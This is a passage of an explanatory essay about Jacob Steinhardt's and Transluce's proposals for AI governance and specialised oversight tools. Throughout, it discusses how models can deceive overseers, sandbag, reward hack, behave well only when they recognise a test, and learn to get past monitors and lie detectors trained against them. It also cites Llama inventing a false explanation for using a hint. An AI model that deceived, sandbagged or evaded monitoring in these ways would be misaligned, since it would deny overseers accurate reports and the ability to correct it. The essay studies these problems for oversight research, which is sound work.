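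One reader called the argument nearly circular, because people partly define a complex system as one that is hard to understand. The reader also pointed out that most of the examples describe a single attempt at control, when people can learn from failure and try again. This objection is good for harms that people can notice and reverse, but much weaker for cases like the cyberattack story, where the first failure could be permanent. Steinhardt had disclosed that GPT-4 wrote parts of the essay, and the reader took this as evidence that such systems are relatively easy to control.

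### Measurement and lower costs

In his 2026 essay *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*, Steinhardt argues that two kinds of technology have repeatedly made regulation work. Better measurement shows who is responsible for a problem, and lower costs make good behaviour affordable. In the methane example, companies began repairing major leaks within days once satellites could trace them to particular operators. Cheap pasteurisation made safe milk normal before governments made it compulsory. He proposes five levers for AI, each with a precedent:

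| Lever | Precedent | Use in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking trends | Records of carbon dioxide in the air | Measuring how long a task AI agents can finish, and how much computing power training takes |
| Public scores | Fuel-efficiency ratings for cars | Rating models for deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) |
| Standard evaluations | Repeatable laboratory tests of cars | Giving regulators the same tests for every developer |
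| Cheaper audits | Wind and solar power | Automating the analysis of what AI agents do, as Docent does |
| Audits that protect trade secrets | Electric cars, which cut emissions without giving up convenience | Letting outsiders test a model without copying it |

Standard evaluations matter because the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both expect developers to test their models, but developers largely decide how. Lowering their cost matters too, because METR, the independent evaluator, often spends months of staff time on a single set of tests. An auditor could protect trade secrets by running tests inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that the model's parameters can't leave. A company could use cryptographic proofs to show that it trained a model in a certain way without revealing the details.

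Public scores are the riskiest of the five, because companies will train their models to do well on them. Car testing had this problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory tests and reduce their emissions only then. A model that recognises an evaluation could similarly behave well only while it is being tested.

It also matters who does the measuring. A dispute in November 2026 supports the argument in Transluce's founding letter that developers can't be the main judges of their own safety. METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that the company had understated how much its AI progress was accelerating. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A secure enclave wouldn't have solved this, since METR had already seen the evidence that was withheld from the public.

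### Other ways to reduce the risk

Steinhardt recommends this work to technically skilled people over two common alternatives, safety research inside AI companies and policy work. He thinks safety research inside the companies does little to change their incentives, because leaders can override it under commercial pressure. He says technical people who go into policy give up their advantage to compete with experienced operators in a crowded field.

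The case for working inside the companies is stronger than he acknowledges. Outside testers can discover that a model deceives people, but only its developer can retrain it. Most of the precautions he suggested in 2023, such as training models to have limited aims, are also ones only a developer can take.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues for direct policy work. As quoted in *I do admit, it's not obvious developing this is helping?*, she says no scientific result will replace advocacy, because the public and lawmakers know too little about AI to grasp what findings mean on their own, so findings have to come with recommendations and enforcement. Jim Babcock replied that evaluations also help experts understand the situation. Steinhardt's examples partly support Elmore, since satellites found the methane but the EU still had to set the standard for fuel imports.

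Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, wrote the guest post on Steinhardt's blog, "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire". She argued that a pause would leave safety researchers with nothing stronger than GPT-4 to study, and would push development into secret labs and less careful countries. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so AI could leap ahead when it ended. If chip performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, it would be 16 times higher after ten years. A worldwide pause might avoid some of these problems, but she thought it unlikely and feared that enforcing it could lead to permanent tyranny.

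Her point about research is weaker now, because a pause today would leave researchers with far more capable models than GPT-4. Her concerns about secret labs and better chips still apply. She also disagrees with Steinhardt about deception. She expects training to remove secret plots because they don't help a model earn good ratings, but in his example deception earns better ratings once the model is good enough at it.

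### The debate in late 2026

Steinhardt writes in his essay that more than a lack of political will holds back governance, since voters and policymakers already want to regulate AI. He thinks they lack good measurements, cheap evaluations and well-specified policies. Many people in the industry now agree that tools are missing. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the workers had asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes their statement, in which they ask for both "technical and governance tools".

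In September, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as also calling on governments to make international coordination a top priority.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain.

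Steinhardt's levers would help with part of this plan. Outside testing needs standard evaluations, and cheap ones would also weaken Sacks's objection, because large companies can afford expensive tests more easily than their smaller rivals can. But better measurement would not settle whether a government should have the power to block training, or whether it would use that power fairly. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) raises the same worry about concentrated power and favours narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. This position depends even more on good measurement than Amodei's does.

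Others want to go further. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. To verify it, each country would probably have to track the other's large training runs, and Steinhardt says the methods for this are still at an early stage. Better methods would make cheating easier to detect, but the two governments would still have to agree to slow down.

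## Can specialised AI oversee AI?

In *Oversight Assistants*, Steinhardt argues that specialised AI can oversee AI if people build it for that purpose. Ordinary chatbots will become superhuman overseers only once AI in general is superhuman, which he thinks is too late. He wants models that are superhuman at helping people examine other AI models, even if they are ordinary at everything else.

He thinks this is possible because AI has improved fastest where training data is plentiful, and oversight can produce its own data, since failures are easier to check than to find. For example, finding a request that leads a coding assistant to slip malware into a user's program may take a long search, but an expert who has the program can confirm the malware fairly quickly. Each confirmed failure can then help train a better overseer. Steinhardt adds that checking can still take work, because people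 often have to think hard about exactly which behaviour worries them.

He divides oversight into asking what a model did, what it could do and why. Transluce has built tools for all three.

### Investigator agents

Investigator agents look for things a model could do. Each is a language model that learns by repeating four steps:

1. The investigator reads a description of a behaviour and writes a prompt that might cause it.
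2. The subject model responds to the prompt.
3. A judge scores the response against the description.
4. Training makes the investigator more likely to write prompts like those that scored well.

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, mostly on Llama-3.1 8B. Working out which prompt would produce a given response is much harder than getting a model's response to a given prompt. So they first collected a million passages of web text, recorded how Llama continued each one, and trained the investigator to predict each passage from its continuation.

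They then rewarded prompts that made the target response more likely. The investigator soon relied on one strategy, writing "repeat after me" followed by the target text. Entropy, a measure of how varied its prompts were, fell from 0.90 to 0.40. To fix this, the researchers trained further investigators in turn and penalised each for reusing the earlier ones' strategies. Together these investigators reached an entropy of 1.43, and their best prompts also worked better.

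The more realistic tests used written criteria instead of exact text. For 3,600 of them, the investigator had to get Llama to support a common misconception, such as the belief that red capes anger bulls. Its prompt for that example was a question about which visual and auditory cues matadors use, and Llama's response included the claim that the cape's colour helps to provoke the bull. The full method succeeded on 85.2% of the misconception criteria and on 80.7% of 3,804 criteria for disturbed behaviour from a psychiatric manual.

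Those figures count a success if any of 25 prompts worked. The investigator trained only to work backwards scored 81.7% and 75.5%, so the later training added just 3.5 and 5.2 points. Llama also judged its own responses, so the judge may have shared the subject model's blind spots.

### The propensity bound

This loop has trouble with rare behaviours. If none of the investigator's prompts ever produces the behaviour, every score is zero and the investigator has nothing to learn from. Chowdhury and colleagues dealt with this in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025) by introducing the propensity bound, or PRBO. The investigator proposes responses as well as prompts, and its score depends partly on how likely the subject model would be to give those responses itself:

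PRBO = E_q[log p(y|x) − log q(y|x) + λ · J(x, y)]

Here x is a prompt, y is a response, and E_q is the average over the pairs that the investigator proposes.

- **log p(y|x)** is the log of the probability that the subject model gives response y to prompt x. It is very low if the investigator has forced an unnatural response.
- **−log q(y|x)** uses the investigator's own probability of proposing y. It is zero if the investigator always proposes the same response to a prompt, and higher if it finds many.
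- **λ · J(x, y)** is the judge's score multiplied by a weight, λ. A larger λ makes it worthwhile to look for rarer behaviours.

Whatever the investigator proposes, PRBO is a lower bound on the average of log E_p[exp(λJ)] over its prompts, which is calculated from the subject model's own responses. Suppose λ is 5 and the judge gives only 0 or 1. For a single prompt, PRBO can be at most 5 if the model always shows the behaviour, about 2.8 if it does so one time in ten, about 0.9 if one time in a hundred, and 0 if never. A poor investigator will therefore underestimate the problem, but it can't overestimate it except through sampling error or mistakes by the judge.

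Transluce gives an imagined example in *Foundation Models for Oversight*. An overseer is looking for prompts that make a model switch spontaneously from English to another language in the middle of a response. Its reward is PRBO plus two more terms: log p₀(x), which is higher for more natural prompts, and −log q(x), which is higher when the overseer proposes a wider variety of prompts. With λ = 5, the invented figures are:

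| Round | Kind of prompt | log p₀(x) | log p(y\|x) | Judge's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for an answer half in English and half in Spanish | −29.7 | −13.8 | 0.09 | −43.1 |
| 2 | Quotes a grandmother's Spanish saying and asks what it means | −12.4 | −5.8 | 0.44 | −16.0 |
| 3 | Varied questions tied to another language, such as one about the Portuguese word *saudade* | −12.8 | −5.2 | 0.66 | −14.7 |

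The totals omit both −log q terms, which the example describes only in words. The first prompt fails because the user requested the switch, so it isn't spontaneous. Most of the improvement in round 2 comes from more natural prompts (17.3 points) and more natural responses (8 points), while the judge's score adds less than 2 points. Without log p₀(x), which isn't part of PRBO, the totals would be −13.4, −3.6 and −1.9, and their order would stay the same.

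Chowdhury and colleagues used PRBO on open-weight Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. According to *3b1b Talent*, a page where the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown presents Transluce to job seekers, their agents found previously unknown behaviours, including models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming messages. Steinhardt writes that this project and Li's together searched more than 40 million tokens of input, and also found models getting angry with users and reinforcing delusions.

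Transluce has since applied automated elicitation to newer models. Chowdhury, Laidlaw, Steinhardt and others published *WeirdChat*, a catalogue of unexpected behaviours in six open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B. It gives the context needed to reproduce each behaviour, so other researchers can check the findings.

Finding a behaviour proves that it is possible, but gives little evidence of how often users will encounter it. Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann said in a 2025 talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, that overseers also need to know how likely the triggering situations are in real use. Transluce is building simulated users to estimate this. Comparisons between models also depend on how good the search is. A rival method, *BLOOM-WILT*, drew out more of the target behaviour than a baseline auditor in 30 of 32 tests, which changed which models appeared safest.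 A public safety score of the kind Steinhardt proposes could therefore change because the investigator improved, even if the models stayed the same.

### Neuron descriptions

Transluce's work on neurons is Steinhardt's clearest evidence that a specialised model can beat a larger general-purpose one. OpenAI had earlier used GPT-4 to explain what makes each neuron active. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reported that most of the explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4's were worse than people's.

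In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model to describe neurons. They first generated several descriptions of each neuron and gave each description to a second model, which predicted how active the neuron would be on each word of a text. The more closely the predictions matched the real activations, the higher the description scored. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the best descriptions and used it to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The trained model outperformed GPT-4, which Steinhardt thinks is probably about ten times larger, and its descriptions were about as good as a human expert's on automatic measures.

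This supports his claim for a narrow task where the right answer is available for every example. It is much harder to establish the right answer when the question is whether an AI agent has deceived someone.

### Docent

Docent analyses agent records, and a single collection can contain 400 million tokens, far more than anyone could read. The user starts with a general worry, such as whether an agent is reward hacking. Docent finds relevant examples and asks follow-up questions until the user has a precise criterion, then searches the records for evidence.

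Transluce used it to investigate why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. The newer model ran out of time on 49% of tasks, compared with 29% for the older one, and the test's instructions never mentioned a time limit. According to 3Blue1Brown, Transluce concluded that the time-outs explained the drop. This is a good example for Steinhardt's argument because anyone can check the answer by counting time-outs. It also shows that a benchmark score can mislead people about what a model can do.

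### Predictive Concept Decoders

A neuron description covers one small unit, but a model's behaviour usually depends on many units together. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a system trained to answer questions about a model's activations as a whole. An encoder reads the subject model's activations and reduces them, for each token, to the 16 most active of 32,768 learned concepts. A decoder, which is an adapted copy of the subject model, receives only those concepts and a question in plain English. A person can then look at the concepts to see what the answer could have been based on.

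Most of the training needs no human labels. The researchers cut web text into short pieces, gave the encoder the activations for one piece, and trained the decoder to predict the next piece. Then they trained the decoder to answer questions about the subject model's assumptions about its user.

In one test, researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for large prime numbers it didn't know and gave it each answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a clever mathematical trick. The decoder revealed the hint much more often. However, the best-performing version received the full activations, without the short list of 16 concepts that makes the system easy to check. The 16-concept version began to work only when trained on 72 million tokens.

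The decoder also did better than Llama at naming a concept that the researchers had inserted into Llama's activations. They adapted this test from Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who had found that Claude Opus 4 detected an inserted concept about 20% of the time.

The decoder's answers about motives are harder to trust. Llama usually gave the user's safety as its reason for refusing dangerous requests, but about half of the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of a strongly active concept included legal contexts. But that description also covered full stops and references to future events, so this is weak evidence that Llama refused for legal reasons.

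The decoder did better on an arithmetic error. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and the decoder sometimes linked this to dates, such as September 11 and September 9. Earlier research by Transluce had found that suppressing neurons for dates corrects the error, which is direct evidence of the cause.

More training improved the decoder's answers, but its concepts stopped getting much easier to interpret after around 100 million tokens of training. Concepts from an older method, the sparse autoencoder, overtook them in interpretability when it could use 50 at a time. Steinhardt's plan relies on results continuing to improve with scale, but Huang and colleagues had not yet found a way past this plateau.

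### One model for many kinds of oversight

Steinhardt now wants one foundation model to do all these jobs. Under Transluce's plan, each question becomes a short Python program that does something to the subject model and measures the result. The program might change the prompt, alter the activations or train the subject model on new data. The foundation model reads the program and some of its results, and learns to predict the rest.

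The order in which a program prints its results affects what a model learns from them. The sandbagging test, for example, begins with a type of task and ends with the drop in the tested model's score. If the program prints the drop first and the type of task second, a model that predicts the next piece of text has to work backwards from the bad behaviour to its likely cause. An investigator agent does the same thing, but this training can cover any experiment that someone can write as a program.

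Transluce estimates that about 10,000 papers on the science of machine learning contain around ten usable experiments each. An AI model would turn these experiments into about 100,000 programs. Running each program on 10,000 inputs would produce a billion records, or about a trillion tokens. It wouldn't matter if the model misunderstood a paper, because the training data would come from running the program.

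The plan gives targets for the first three stages:

| Stage | Training records | Parameters | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 10,000 | 1 to 8 billion | The model learns individual tasks |
| 2 | About 100,000 | 8 to 30 billion | Training on about 100 tasks improves results on each |
| 3 | 1 to 10 million | 30 to 100 billion | The model does well without extra training on the task |

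Reinforcement learning would follow, to help the model find rare behaviours. Finally, people would write their own questions and rate the model's programs and answers.

Most of this is still a plan. Steinhardt's September 2026 talk included first results such as scaling laws (formulas relating performance to the scale of training) for hard tasks like elicitation. The results listed in the talk's abstract do not include improvement on one task carrying over to another, or reliable answers to users' own questions. Without those, Transluce would have a set of large specialised models rather than a general overseer.

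Transluce also writes that the training data can never be wrong because it comes from real experiments, but that is true only of what each program measures. The sandbagging program uses an explicit label to mark a safety evaluation, so it could miss a model that recognises tests by subtler signs. Many programs also contain an AI judge, which can make mistakes. Transluce plans to have people check whether the programs match the questions, but it aims for them to rate most of the programs accurate, and an auditor would need a higher standard.

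### Objections

Some failures may be too hard to check even after someone finds them. A reader of *Oversight Assistants* gave the example of a reward hack clever enough to fool expert programmers. Steinhardt replied that complicated properties should break down into simpler ones that people can verify, and that a good enough assistant could understand how the pieces fit together. But he argued in his essay on complex systems that serious failures often come from interactions between parts that each work properly, which is a reason to doubt his reply. Breaking properties down this way is a reasonable research goal, but he has not yet shown that it works for cases like the reader's.

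Another reader suspected that the neuron explainer had learned to write descriptions that please an AI judge. Steinhardt answered that the score depends on how well a description predicts real activations, not on a judge's opinion. He conceded that the explainer was probably exploiting the simulator to some extent, but said that higher-scoring descriptions did seem better when spot-checked by hand. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, notes that this kind of scoring can reward descriptions that are too broad. For example, "the word stop" can score well as a description of a neuron that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Someone who relied on that description could misunderstand what the neuron does.

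The most serious objection is that a model could learn to deceive its overseer. If developers use an overseer's scores in training, they reward the subject model for anything that gets past it. The first reader noted that using overseers only for audits would give the model less chance to learn this, but would also make them less useful. Steinhardt hopes that a powerful enough overseer would catch the deception. He also expected overseers to be much smaller than the leading models, and so less likely to develop strange behaviour themselves. His largest overseer now has 1.1 trillion parameters, which weakens that argument.

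Experiments on lie detectors give his hope some support. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used a detector to send suspicious answers to trusted reviewers during training. Undetected deception fell from 34% in a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion. But *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that those figures assume a detector that catches 99% of lies. The trend is reliable only if the detector catches at least 80%, and it can change when the model meets unfamiliar kinds of data. The same paper cites evidence that oversight succeeds less often as the gap in ability between the overseer and the subject model grows. Steinhardt's hope depends on specialised training making up for that gap, and the success on neurons doesn't show that it can do so when the subject model is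 trying to hide something.

### Anthropic's similar approach

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change on 3 December 2026, when it turned from trying to explain neural networks fully to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that the team changed course because fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic is building monitors that use tools of this kind on its deployed models, although the team says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

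This partly supports Steinhardt's technical bet, because a leading developer has also chosen to translate activations into text, though so far only as a secondary safeguard. It gives less support to his hope that outsiders can do the work. Anthropic can read its own models' activations, but Transluce would need permission. Even PRBO, which measures only the subject model's responses, requires the probabilities that the model assigns to them. Even a cheap, well-trained outside overseer could therefore depend on the developer for the data it needs.
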